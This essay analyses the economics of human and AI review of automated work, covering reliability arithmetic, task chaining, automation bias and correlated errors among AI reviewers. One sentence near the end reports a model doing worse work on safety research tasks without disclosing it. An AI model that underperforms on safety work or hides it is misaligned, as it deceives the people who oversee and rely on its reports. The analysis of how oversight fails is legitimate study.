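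If a bad product costs the firm $100, a check saves about $32 at 95% reliability, $7.65 at 99% and $0.80 at 99.9%. A check that costs $8 is therefore well worth buying at 95% reliability but loses a little money at 99%. At 99.9%, it pays only if a bad product costs the firm more than about $1,000. For a check to save as much at 99.9% reliability as it does at 95%, a bad product would have to cost the firm about forty times as much.

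A fortyfold rise in volume would also restore the total number of products the reviewer saves. But as with the report-writing firm, extra volume does not make a check worth buying if each check costs more than it saves.

These figures rely on Kremer's assumption that mistakes in different tasks are independent, which may not hold when one AI system does all the steps. Suppose an unclear instruction causes all ten steps to fail on the same 5% of products. Each step is still 95% reliable, but 95% of the products are good instead of 60%, and the final reviewer raises that share by 4 percentage points instead of 32. Firms also choose where to place their checks, and *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) studies when firms benefit from letting AI do several steps in a row.

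*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a trial in a motor factory where one operator used to run a machine that dips circuit boards, solder motor cables by hand and inspect the finished motors. A robot took over the soldering, while the operator went on inspecting. In a little over five hours, the inspections found two failures in 324 operations, and each took about 47 seconds to repair.

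The operator's inspection work survived as part of a wider job, but the operator found a fault in only about 0.6% of operations. Higher output would add little inspection work. The robot could nearly double the speed of its stage, but that stage is a small part of making a motor, so the factory would produce only about 5% more. The trial did not measure how many faults the operator missed or what an escaped fault would have cost, so it cannot show whether the inspection was worth its cost.

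### Why the remaining errors may still need a reviewer

The ten-step example assumes every failure costs the same, but AI may remove the cheap failures and leave the expensive ones. Suppose that, of 1,000 products, 391 have a trivial fault that costs $10 and ten have a serious fault that costs $5,000. A reviewer who catches 80% of both saves the firm about $43,000. If AI then eliminates every trivial fault, the number of bad products falls by about 98%, but the reviewer still saves the firm $40,000.

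Similarly, automating most cases may not save most of the labour. *The Last Human Gate* (2026), a paper on automating governance reviews, points out that a high success rate on routine cases does not show whether the remaining cases take more work than average. If the hardest 10% of cases took half the reviewers' time, software that handled all the others perfectly would free only half their hours.

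This seems to me the most important objection to the simple arithmetic, but it holds only if the reviewer can still find serious errors when they are rare. In the example, the reviewer used to see a fault in two products out of five and now sees one in a hundred. If the reviewer then caught only 20% of serious faults, the savings would be $10,000 instead of $40,000.

AI may also be much less reliable at some tasks than at others. If nine steps are 99.9% reliable and one is 80% reliable, about a fifth of the products are bad, and a final reviewer raises the share of good products by 16.6 points. But checking only the weak step would raise it by 15.9 points, so the firm needs far less checking than the number of failures suggests. The firm also has a strong incentive to improve that step, because it causes nearly every failure.

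Finally, firms may use more reliable AI to attempt harder things. Kremer allows firms to choose how many tasks a product involves, and shows that more reliable workers go with more complicated products. The best number of tasks satisfies

−ln q = B′(n) / B(n)

The left side is roughly the share of products lost by adding one more task, and the right side is the proportional gain in value per task from the added complexity. If that value grows as n^β, with β between 0 and 1, the best number of tasks is β / (−ln q). At that number, the share of good products is e^(−β), however reliable each task becomes.

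In this special case, better AI does not reduce the share of bad products. A firm that does best with ten tasks at 95% reliability would choose about 513 at 99.9%. Two products in five would again be bad, and a final reviewer who caught 80% of them would again add 32 points. But checking 513 tasks would take much longer than checking ten. Few firms are also likely to gain so steadily from added complexity. If the gains run out sooner, failures become rarer and the reviewer contributes less.

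### When the checking itself can be automated

These replies show that checking may remain valuable, but the firm could still give the work to AI. The formula for review also applies here, with q replaced by quality after the AI check. Suppose an AI checker catches 80% of the bad products from the ten-step process with 95% reliability at each step. A human reviewer who then catches 80% of the remaining bad products adds 6.4 points instead of 32.

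According to Autor, the value of an extra worker grows in proportion to total output while some tasks still need people. Once machines can do every task, an extra worker is worth only the computing power the firm saves by using a person. This means a firm will pay a reviewer no more than the price of an equally good AI check, however much the product is worth.

The risk may be greatest for people who do little except review. Imas and Shukla argue that firms have the strongest incentive to automate jobs with few tasks. A firm that spends $10 million to automate one task in a 20-task job still needs a worker for the other 19, but the same investment eliminates the whole salary if only one task is left. Gans and Goldfarb argue that measures of AI exposure, which count how many of a job's tasks AI could do, overstate job losses when tasks are complements. Their argument applies less to a dedicated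 reviewer, whose job may contain only one important task.

Pay also becomes harder to predict as full automation approaches. Gans notes in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that a worker's contribution may become more valuable while the firm's alternative to employing that worker improves. A reviewer's pay could therefore rise for some years before the firm automates the job.

Firms can also move checking from one job to another. In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, Gans (2026) finds that the way firms group tasks can protect a senior job while eliminating a less expert one beside it. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans imagines a hospital where radiologists read scans and advise other doctors, while a separate technical employee handles quality assurance and oversees the AI models. When AI begins to read the scans, the hospital could have the radiologists oversee it, and the technical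 job might disappear. Or it could have the radiologists focus on advising other doctors and employ a specialist to monitor the AI.

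## Why firms remove checks between automated steps

In the ten-step example, nobody checked the work until a reviewer examined the finished product. A firm could instead require a person to check the output of each step before work continues. Demirer and colleagues explain why a firm that gives AI several steps in a row may prefer a single check at the end, even if a person does some of those steps better than AI.

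In the model, a firm has to complete a fixed sequence of steps. In a manual step, a person does the work without AI. In an augmented step, AI does the work, and a person prompts it and checks the result. In an automated step, AI does the work and its output goes straight into the next AI step without a person seeing it.

Their example is a data scientist who defines a business question, finds the data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. Suppose the scientist has AI find the data, run the analysis and draft the report. The first two of these steps are automated, while drafting is augmented because the scientist reads the draft. Together, the three steps form an AI chain, a run of consecutive steps done by AI in which a person checks only the final output.

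If that output is wrong, the person has AI run the whole chain again, and keeps doing so until it succeeds. The expected human time is

t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

where t is the time it takes to prompt the AI and check the last step once, and each q is the chance that AI succeeds at one of the steps. The chances multiply, as in O-ring production. A chain that works half the time needs two attempts on average, and so takes 2t.

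### One check for the whole chain

In this formula, the cost of checking, t, is fixed however many steps the chain contains. Adding a step makes each attempt more likely to fail, but it doesn't add a check.

Suppose a process has two steps. Step 1 takes 4 minutes by hand. For step 2, each AI attempt takes 10 minutes to prompt and check and succeeds 90% of the time, so a success takes 11.1 minutes on average. With step 1 done by hand, the total is 15.1 minutes.

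AI can also do step 1, again with a 90% chance of success, but prompting it and checking the result would take 5 minutes per attempt, or an average of 5.6 minutes per success. A person needs only 4 minutes, so a manager who looked at step 1 alone would leave it with the person. But if AI does both steps as a chain, nobody checks step 1 separately, and the total time falls to 10 / (0.9 × 0.9), or 12.3 minutes. The firm saves 4 minutes of manual work and spends an extra 1.2 minutes on repeated attempts.

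The chain is slower than the manual arrangement when AI's chance of success at step 1 is below about 74%. At 70%, the chain takes 15.9 minutes.

A reviewer who only checks the AI's work between the two steps is even harder to justify. In this example, checking step 1 would save time only if it took less than about 1.1 minutes per attempt. By the same formula, when two stretches of AI work take equally long to check, a check between them saves time only if their chances of success add up to less than 100%. If AI gets each stretch right 60% of the time and each check takes 10 minutes, the work takes 33.3 minutes with the middle check and 27.8 without it. So a firm that cares only about time may drop the middle check long before its AI is reliable.

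Demirer and colleagues give a more extreme example with three steps, which take a person 25, 6 and 8 units of time. AI succeeds at them 95%, 30% and 90% of the time. If the firm considers each step separately, it should give the first two to a person and the third to AI, for a total of 35.4 units. Chaining all three takes only 15.6, even though AI usually fails at the middle step. Chaining only the middle and last steps would lose time. The firm automates the middle step because a person doing it would break the chain, and the long first step would then need either a person or its own check.

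The order of the steps matters for the same reason. In another example, AI is fairly good at two steps out of four. If a step that AI does badly separates those two, the firm uses no AI at all and the work takes 28 units of time. If they are next to each other, the firm chains them and the total time falls to 24.2 units. The model treats the order as fixed, but a firm that can change it has a reason to move human work, including review, to the beginning or end of the process.

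### When the last check misses errors

These savings depend on the last check detecting every failure, including failures in earlier steps. In the model, unreliable AI slows the firm down but never leaves an error undetected, which is a strong assumption. A data scientist who reads a well-written report may not notice that the AI used the wrong year's data, but would have been more likely to notice when fetching the data by hand.

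The last check may also take longer when it has to cover more steps. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that chaining can still save time if the extra checking takes less time than the added step would take on its own. In the two-step example, the chain stops saving time if covering step 1 adds more than about 2.2 minutes to each check.

The calculation that follows is an extension of the model, and does not come from Demirer and colleagues. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and d the catch rate of the last check. The share of accepted items that contain an error is then

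(1 − p) × (1 − d) / (1 − (1 − p) × d)

The table applies this idea to the two-step example. It assumes that a person makes no mistakes in step 1 and that checking a step catches 80% of the failures in that step. The last check may be worse at catching failures that began in step 1, because the worker sees only the output of step 2. "Weak" means the last check catches 40% of these failures.

| Arrangement | Minutes per finished item | Items with an escaped error |
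|---|---|---|
| Person does step 1, AI does step 2 | 14.9 | 2.2% |
| AI does both, with a check after each step and a weak last check | 16.4 | 3.5% |
| AI chain, with a last check that catches 80% of all failures | 11.8 | 4.5% |
| AI chain, with a weak last check | 11.3 | 8.4% |

The chain with the weak check is the fastest arrangement, but it lets through almost four times as many errors as the one in which a person does step 1. It is fast partly because a worker who misses a failure doesn't have to repeat the work. A manager who measures only minutes per item would record worse checking as higher productivity.

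Compared with doing step 1 by hand, this chain saves about 3.6 minutes per item and adds 6.2 escaped errors per 100 items. The firm loses money on it if an escaped error costs more than about an hour of the worker's time. With the better last check, the break-even point is a little over two hours.

The problem is worse in chains that fail often. In the three-step example from Demirer and colleagues, an attempt succeeds about 26% of the time. If the last check caught 80% of failed attempts, about 37% of the accepted items would still be wrong.

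The formula also treats attempts as independent, but AI may fail on the same item every time, perhaps because the instructions are unclear. Repeating the chain then doesn't help, and a worker who misses one failure in five will eventually accept a wrong version unless they give up and do the work by hand.

### Hand-offs and the separate reviewer

So far, one worker has done all the human work. Over a longer period, a firm can also change which steps belong to which job. In the model, a worker's wage is proportional to all the skill their job requires, and the firm pays that wage even while the worker is doing something simple. This favours narrow jobs. But when one worker passes work to another, somebody has to explain what has happened so far and put the work into a usable form. The cost of a job is

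total skill × (working time + hand-off time)

An example from the February version of the paper shows how this could affect a reviewer, although Demirer and colleagues do not describe it that way. The first step needs 2 units of skill and 4 units of time. The second, which is much like a short check by an expert, needs 4 units of skill and 2 units of time. Handing the work over takes 5 units of time. Two separate jobs cost 2 × (4 + 5) + 4 × 2, or 26, while one combined job costs 6 × 6, or 36, so the firm employs two people.

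AI then reduces each step to 2 units of skill and 2 of time. Two jobs would now cost 18 and one would cost 16, so the firm merges the two jobs. Somebody still checks the AI's work on both steps, but the firm no longer has a separate expert job.

AI could also make hand-offs quicker, for example by summarising the work for the next person. If the hand-off in this example took less than 4 units of time instead of 5, two jobs would again be cheaper. Demirer and colleagues therefore make no general prediction in the October version about whether AI will make jobs broader or narrower. They say the outcome depends on how much skill and time AI removes from the work, and how much coordination remains.

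The model leaves out independence as a reason to keep a separate reviewer. A worker who supervises a chain has to redo the work if they reject it, so they have a reason to accept a doubtful result. A reviewer in another job may not have that reason, but the model includes only the cost of passing them the work.

### Why the change comes in jumps

The cheapest arrangement can change suddenly while AI improves gradually, as in the O-ring model of automation. Demirer and colleagues show this with two steps, one hard for AI and one easy. They use α for the general quality of AI, which in this example is also its chance of success at the easy step. Its chance of success at the hard step is α¹¹, which is much lower until α is close to 1. The table uses their cost formulas.

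| AI quality (α) | Cheapest arrangement | Time spent working by hand | Time spent prompting and checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | Both steps by hand | 14 | 0 |
| 0.90 | AI does the easy step | 6 | 4.4 |
| 0.93 | AI chain | 0 | 9.6 |
| 1.00 | AI chain | 0 | 4 |

When α rises from 0.90 to 0.93, the worker stops doing the hard step. The time spent prompting and checking more than doubles, because the chain often fails and the worker has to retry. As AI improves further, this time falls to less than it was before the chain. A firm could need more hours of oversight just after it automates a step and far fewer later, so an increase in those hours is weak evidence that the work will last.

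The increase happened here because the chain replaced work done by hand. If a person was already checking the AI's work after each step, as in one version of the earlier two-step process, forming a chain immediately cuts the time spent prompting and checking from 16.7 minutes to 12.3.

Jobs can change just as suddenly. In another example from the February version, a skilled worker does the first step and a less skilled worker does the second. Once α passes about 0.77, it is cheapest to chain both steps and have the less skilled worker supervise them. The skilled job disappears, although AI still fails at the skilled step in almost four out of five attempts.

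This happens because Demirer and colleagues assume that supervising a chain requires only the skill needed to check its last step. The less skilled worker would then have to recognise every failure in work they could not do themselves. If that worker caught 80% of failed attempts, about half of the accepted items would be wrong. A sensible firm that knew how many errors were getting through would keep the skilled worker for longer than in the model.

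### What the data show

Demirer and colleagues tested the model on 872 occupations in O*NET, a US government database that lists each one's tasks. They took their data on AI use from the Anthropic Economic Index, which matches conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to O*NET tasks. By this measure, people used AI for about 13% of the tasks. O*NET does not give the order of tasks, so the researchers had a language model, GPT-5-mini, put them in order.

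They also used 525 groups of business processes from APQC, an organisation whose members record the steps of processes such as procurement in the order they perform them. These records contain no data on AI use, so the researchers matched each step to the O*NET task with the most similar wording and, if the match was close enough, used that task's data.

If firms chain steps together, AI steps should often appear next to each other. In the O*NET data, unbroken runs of AI steps averaged 1.45 steps, longer than when the researchers shuffled the tasks 1,000 times. In the APQC data, the average was 1.16, compared with 1.09 after shuffling. These runs are longer than chance would produce, but still very short. Even if every run in the O*NET data were a true chain, only about 31% of the AI steps would lack a check of their own.

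The researchers then compared 10,708 similar tasks across occupations. People were about 11 percentage points more likely to use AI for a task if they also used it for the task just before or just after. The difference fell to between 4 and 6 points when the researchers adjusted for occupation group or type of activity. Using AI for tasks two places away made no clear difference after the same adjustments.

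In the last test, Demirer and colleagues checked whether people use less AI when the steps it could do are scattered through a process. In the APQC data, among processes with the same share of suitable steps, those with scattering one standard deviation higher had a share of steps done with AI that was 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations lower. In the O*NET data, the effect was close to zero and not statistically significant, although the February version had reported one. Demirer and colleagues think the APQC data suit this test better because practitioners recorded the order of the steps. But the size of the APQC result depends on how similar the wording must be to count as a match. The estimate was negative at every threshold they tried, but ranged from −0.11 to −0.63.

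None of these data record whether anyone checked the work between two AI steps, which is their biggest limitation for judging the future of review roles. The tests count a step as done by AI whether a person worked through it with Claude or told Claude to do it. Among tasks that people mostly handed over, the adjusted effect of a neighbouring AI task fell to one or two percentage points and was often not statistically significant. The results fit the model, but showing that firms have removed checkpoints would require records of which outputs people looked at before the next step began.

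The clustering may have other explanations. GPT-5-mini may have put similar tasks next to each other, and AI tends to be useful for similar tasks whether or not anyone chains them. When the researchers tested GPT-5-mini on APQC processes, it put 70% of neighbouring pairs in the right order, compared with 50% by chance. Using the APQC order avoids this problem, but neighbouring steps with similar wording may have received the same label for AI use. Only 15% of the APQC steps had a close enough match, and the researchers counted the rest as done without AI.

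The usage data also come from a single AI company, so the researchers counted a task as manual if people did it with another company's AI. They also counted tasks as manual if Anthropic had filtered out the Claude conversations about them, and these made up about a third of the tasks Anthropic had matched. Both choices probably make the measured chains too short. The index dates from 2025, and Demirer and colleagues expect chains to grow longer as AI improves.

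## How many errors human and AI reviewers catch

In the examples so far, each reviewer has had a fixed catch rate, usually 70% or 80%. Real catch rates depend on how common errors are, how good the AI is and how hard the reviewer tries. In the report-writing example, a check was worth $7 at an error rate of 2%, but it would be worth $5 if the catch rate fell from 70% to 50%.

### Why people miss a machine's mistakes

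Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI that audits software for security flaws, explains that this bias leads people to make errors of commission, when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, when they miss a problem because the system did not flag it.

Consultants made the first kind of error in an experiment with GPT-4, a model from 2023. The researchers chose a business problem that looked ordinary but that GPT-4 handled badly. Lijo reports that consultants without AI took an average of 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those who had GPT-4 and some guidance on using it took an average of 26.2 minutes but were right only 60% of the time. Lijo calculates that using the AI was worthwhile only if catching and undoing a wrong answer later took less than about 47 minutes of a consultant's time.

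People also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Someone who has seen hundreds of healthy blood cells becomes more inclined to call the next one healthy. A second reviewer may not help much. According to *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people who see the same low rate of positive cases can develop the same bias, so their mistakes do not cancel out.

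The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem in her 1983 paper "Ironies of automation". As *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* summarises it, automation leaves people with the hardest tasks but takes away the routine practice that kept them good at those tasks. It also makes them watch a system that rarely fails, which people do worse the longer they watch.

Some recent medical evidence is consistent with the idea that reviewers lose skill when they practice less. In one study, experienced doctors working without AI found growths called adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their hospitals introduced AI assistance and 22.4% afterward. But the study covered only 19 doctors, and critics noted that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection.

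Firms can reduce automation bias by asking reviewers to decide before they see the AI's answer. This catches more errors, but each check takes longer and so costs more. The AI's explanations help when they make its answer easy to verify, but otherwise they can increase people's trust in wrong answers.

### Effort falls as the AI improves

A reviewer may pay less attention when the AI is good, because attention takes effort and seldom changes the result. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022) tested this on 181 professional recruiters. Each reviewed 44 résumés for a software job and chose whom to interview, judging only mathematical ability. The résumés came from real survey data that included maths scores, so Dell'Acqua could check the recruiters' answers.

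Dell'Acqua randomly gave the recruiters perfect AI recommendations, good ones, worse ones or none, and told them which kind they had. Recruiters with better AI judged the candidates less accurately than those with worse AI, spent less time on each résumé and were more likely to accept the recommendation automatically. The difference came mainly from more experienced recruiters.

A simplified version of Dell'Acqua's model shows how this can happen. Suppose a careful look always reveals the right answer, but takes effort that offsets 10% of the value the recruiter places on a right answer. If the AI is wrong 15% of the time, the recruiter looks carefully and makes no mistakes. If it is wrong 5% of the time, the recruiter follows it and makes mistakes in 5% of cases. The better AI leads to worse decisions here, although a perfect AI would eliminate the mistakes again.

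Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, develop a fuller model of this choice. A worker can do a task by hand, have AI do it and check the result, or accept the AI's work unchecked. If the worker uses AI, the chance of a correct result is

p_a + (1 − p_a) × φ(s) × p_w

Here p_a is the AI's chance of being right and p_w is the worker's. The catch rate, φ(s), rises with checking effort s, but each extra unit of effort adds less. A worker who finds an error redoes the task by hand. Checking is worth the effort to the worker if

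(1 − p_a) × ((b + l) × p_w − C_w) × φ(s) > C_v(s)

The worker gains b from a success and loses l from a failure. C_w is the cost of doing the task by hand, and C_v(s) is the cost of checking.

In one of their examples, a worker gains 8 units from success and loses 6 from failure. The worker gets the task right 75% of the time by hand, but loses 1.6 units each time by working manually, and is bad at spotting the AI's mistakes. When the AI is right 60% of the time, the worker does the task by hand, because that is worth 2.9 units on average and accepting the AI's work is worth 2.4. When the AI improves to 65%, accepting its work is worth 3.1, so the worker switches and the share of correct results falls from 75% to 65%.

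A worker who can catch a little over 70% of the AI's errors with reasonable effort would check in both cases. That worker's results would improve from about 82% correct to 84%. Huang and colleagues conclude that AI can widen the gap between good and bad checkers even when everyone acts rationally. They also find that rewarding visible checking leads more workers to check. Their model concerns people who could do the task themselves, but a dedicated reviewer faces a similar choice between checking properly and just approving.

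Huang and colleagues show how to estimate a catch rate from one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-rays. The AI alone got 14 completely right, the clinician alone got 17, and the clinician with AI got 15. In the model, these scores mean the clinician caught only about 9% of the AI's errors, while spending about a third less time on each case than without AI. The estimate depends on a difference of one X-ray between the AI alone and the clinician with AI, so it is more useful as an example of the method than as a measure of clinicians' ability.

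### What happens when people see the AI's answer

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test with 227 professional radiologists. The radiologists judged chest X-rays with or without the AI's predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history. Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists' answers with the combined opinion of five experienced specialists. The AI was an image classifier from 2019, trained on about 250,000 X-rays.

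This AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but showing them its predictions did not improve their average accuracy. Their accuracy rose when the predictions were confident and fell when they were uncertain. Seeing the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have, improved the radiologists' accuracy.

On average, the radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, which is the opposite of automation bias. They also treated the AI as an independent second opinion, although both had looked at the same image. Suppose a radiologist thinks disease is as likely as not, and then sees a shadow on the X-ray that raises the chance to 80%. If the AI has separate evidence that also points to 80%, the combined chance is about 94%. But if its prediction is based on the same shadow, the chance is still about 80%.

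Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone, rather than to a radiologist who sees the AI's answer. Radiologists would then handle only the cases in which they do better alone.

Many other experiments have found a similar pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 of them, mostly with older kinds of AI. It measured differences in standard deviations so that results from different tasks could be averaged. People working with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two working alone. Working together improved on people alone by 0.46 when the people were better than the AI, but did 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

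Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever did better alone, people or AI, by 0.35. The margins of error for this shortfall and the earlier one overlap, so it is unclear whether newer AI has made the shortfall larger or smaller. Results were better when people and AI did different parts of the task.

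Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone. AI agents also did most of the searching and data extraction, and the researchers made small checks. The analysis covers only peer-reviewed papers, so many of the models were probably older than the ones firms use now. The results combine speed, accuracy and creative quality, so they don't measure the share of errors that reviewers catch.

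Still, these averages suggest that adding a person to a better AI system does not always make it safer. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes a medical experiment in which doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for doctors without it and 92% for GPT-4 alone. The doctors with GPT-4 had access to better answers than their own but made little use of them.

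### When an AI reviewer checks first

A firm can also use AI to check the work. In the earlier example, 4% of reports contain an error, an escaped error costs $500, and a human check costs $8 and catches 70% of errors. If an AI reviewer catches 60% of errors at $0.50 a report, 1.6% of reports still contain one. A person who then catches 70% of those saves the firm $5.60 a report, which is less than the $8 the check costs. The firm therefore cuts the human reviewer, even though the person catches a larger share of the errors they check for than the AI does.

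The firm gains $11.50 a report by using only the AI reviewer, $6 by using only the person and $9.10 by using both. But errors go undetected in 1.6% of reports with only the AI, 1.2% with only the person and 0.48% with both. With these costs, the AI can replace the person without being nearly as good, because the human check becomes unprofitable once the AI catches about 43% of errors.

This calculation assumes that the person is equally good at catching the errors the AI finds and those it misses. Some errors may be hard for both of them. Alternatively, the person may be good at finding exactly what the AI overlooks. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that also works here. If the two reviewers miss shares m₁ and m₂ of the errors, the share that both miss is

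m₁ × m₂ + r × √(m₁ × (1 − m₁) × m₂ × (1 − m₂))

The correlation r is zero if their misses are independent and positive if they tend to miss the same errors.

| How their misses overlap | Share of the AI's misses that the person catches | Value of the human check at a 4% error rate | Value at a 6% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| They never miss the same error | 100% | $8.00 | $12.00 |
| Independent | 70% | $5.60 | $8.40 |
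| Correlation of 0.3 | 53% | $4.25 | $6.38 |
| The AI misses everything the person misses | 25% | $2.00 | $3.00 |

At a 4% error rate, the human check breaks even only if the person catches every error the AI misses. At 6%, the firm keeps the person if their misses are independent of the AI's, but even a correlation of 0.1 makes the check lose money. So a reviewer's overall catch rate matters less to the firm than how many of the AI's misses they catch. The firm can measure that only by having people check some reports that the AI has passed.

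People are most useful when they can find errors that the AI cannot detect. In the food-benefit simulation in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, combining the AI's flags with ordinary review met the target for payment errors in 25 jurisdictions, even when the AI flagged only 60% of the errors it could in principle detect. Reviewing only flagged cases met the target in 21 jurisdictions, even when the AI flagged every error it could in principle detect.

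### Shared blind spots

If AI reviewers make different mistakes from one another, a firm could use several of them instead of a person. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to say whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. Kohli converts this into a number of independent votes with the formula

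k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

By this measure, the nine models were worth about 2.2 votes, while human judges were worth between 4.0 and 5.8, depending on the dataset. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such pair on average. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. The best single model did about as well as the panel.

Kohli counted an answer as right if it matched the most common answer among 100 people, so some of the models' shared errors may be reasonable disagreements with human opinion. That scoring method also gives the human judges an advantage. But other tests have found that models share errors on questions with factual answers.

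Using models from different developers helps only a little. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on true and false claims, reading the models' judgments from their internal activity. Errors were less correlated between models from different families (0.26) than between models from the same family (0.36), but the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower, at 8.9% instead of 9.8%. Even this small benefit disappeared with another way of reading the judgments. Each model's error rate affected the results about as much as the correlation did, so a firm may do better with a more accurate second checker than with one from a different developer.

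*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models also tend to share more of their errors. As AI reviewers improve, each may catch more errors, but a second reviewer may find fewer of the errors the first one missed. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found even higher correlations, between 0.74 and 0.82, when models from three companies forecast the answers to 568 questions. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because an unexpected event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

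*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) measured how often 67 models all failed on the same question. This almost never happened on multiple-choice tests, but it did happen on open-ended mathematics and coding problems. On those problems, estimates of the rate based on the correlation between pairs of models were too low by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3. Most review work is open-ended, so a firm that tests its AI reviewers with multiple-choice questions could badly underestimate how often they all miss the same error.

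A human reviewer is more valuable when AI reviewers miss the same errors, as Catalini and colleagues expected them to, though this may not save the job. Suppose the report-writing firm adds a second AI reviewer that also catches 60% of errors. If the two AI reviewers' misses are independent, 16% of errors get past both, and a person whose misses are independent of theirs would save $2.24 a report. With Kohli's correlation of 0.39 between the AI reviewers' misses, about 25% get past both and the person would save $3.55. That is well below the $8 the human check costs, while the second AI reviewer still saves $2.92 for perhaps $0.50. The human check would pay for itself only if an escaped error cost more than about $1,130.

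### How AI reviewers fail

AI reviewers have particular trouble checking their own work. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models failed, on average, to correct 64.5% of the errors in their own output that they could correct when the same errors seemed to come from someone else. The figure for Claude Sonnet 4, one of the better models in the test, was 41.4%. These models are now old, but the result is a reason to be careful about having one model both write and check a report.

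AI reviewers may also favour AI-written work. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), they scored AI-written research papers higher than papers by people. Human judges then compared the papers in the 15 pairs with the largest gaps in favour of AI. They preferred the human paper in 56.7% of comparisons and the AI paper in 33.3%. This was a small sample of the most extreme cases, so it does not show how common the bias is.

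Sometimes an AI reviewer misses errors only because it does not look up the relevant figures. In Lijo's experiment, Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked briefs containing nine figures each, and Lijo had planted one wrong figure in some of them. When the model could look up only one line of the company accounts, it caught 32% of the planted errors. With three lookups it caught 48%, and with nine it caught them all. In the tests where the model chose how much to check, it corrected the wrong figure every time it looked up a line that exposed the error.

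How carefully an AI reviewer checks therefore depends partly on its instructions. Lijo found that understating the error rate made the model check less. Adding an instruction to treat claims about past accuracy as unverified barely helped, and wrong figures still got through in 17.5% of briefs. Lijo also had the model review 20 unaltered drafts from a cheaper model, without telling it how reliable they were. The reviewer checked every line and found nothing to correct, because the drafts had no errors. Writing and checking the briefs this way cost 2.2 times as much as having Claude Sonnet 5.5 write them without review.

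Effort can also vary with the subject. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models did worse work on some safety research tasks without disclosing it.

### Passing one review and passing them all

*The Last Human Gate*, the September 2026 paper on governance reviews, tests AI on a more complete review job. Large companies often require several approvals, or gates, before they buy software, connect systems or release an application. The paper's test, DGF-Bench, contains 300 fictional projects, each with five or six gates for matters such as security, contracts and cost. At each gate, the AI reads the documents and decides whether the project can proceed, needs changes or should stop. To pass, it must make the right decision, list exactly the right problems and actions, quote its evidence correctly and stay within its authority.

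| Model | Gates passed | Projects with every gate passed | Expected if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.0% | 76.9% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.3% | 42.3% | 36% |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 74.2% | 24.7% | 19% |

The last column is a rough calculation that multiplies each model's average success rate across the gates, as in O-ring production. The actual results are somewhat better, which suggests that failures cluster in the same projects. But a model that passes five out of six gates on average still gets through fewer than half of the projects without a failure. The results also varied between attempts. When the models repeated 15 projects three times, Gemini completed nine every time, Luna three and DeepSeek none.

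Most of these failures would not have let a bad project through. Gemini made the right decision at every gate and failed only because of how it presented its evidence. When *The Last Human Gate* counts correct evidence in a different format, Gemini completes 95% of projects. Luna and DeepSeek each wrongly approved one project at one gate. A person correcting every formatting failure would have a lot of work, but little of it would involve catching dangerous errors.

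DGF-Bench uses synthetic projects and supplies the company's rules and the relevant facts in a structured form. An ordinary program that followed those rules passed all 1,700 gates. The results therefore show how well AI can carry out a clearly specified review, but real reviewers also have to find missing facts and interpret vague policies. The benchmark included no human reviewers for comparison.

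*Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025) reports that, on average, 76% of the AI's checks on real application forms needed no human follow-up. This figure includes checks where the AI was wrong in a way an evaluator could recognise immediately, such as an error over capital letters, so somebody still has to read the results.

### When exceptions cancel the saving

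*The Last Human Gate* also gives a formula for the hours that remain when people keep the hardest cases. In a slightly condensed form, it is

hours after ÷ hours before = φ × η + (1 − φ) × μ + r

φ is the share of the original hours that went on cases people still have to handle. η is how long those cases take now compared with before. μ is the share of the original time that people still spend on the other cases, for example to sign them off, and r covers the extra hours for corrections and upkeep. The saving disappears when the total reaches 1.

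In the paper's example, people keep the hardest 20% of cases, which used to take 40% of the hours. If each of these cases now takes 50% longer, they use 60% of the original hours. If people also spend a tenth as long as before on the other cases (6% of the original hours), and corrections and upkeep take another 10%, the firm needs 76% of its original hours, even though AI handles four cases out of five. It would save no hours if the hardest cases took 2.1 times as long as before.

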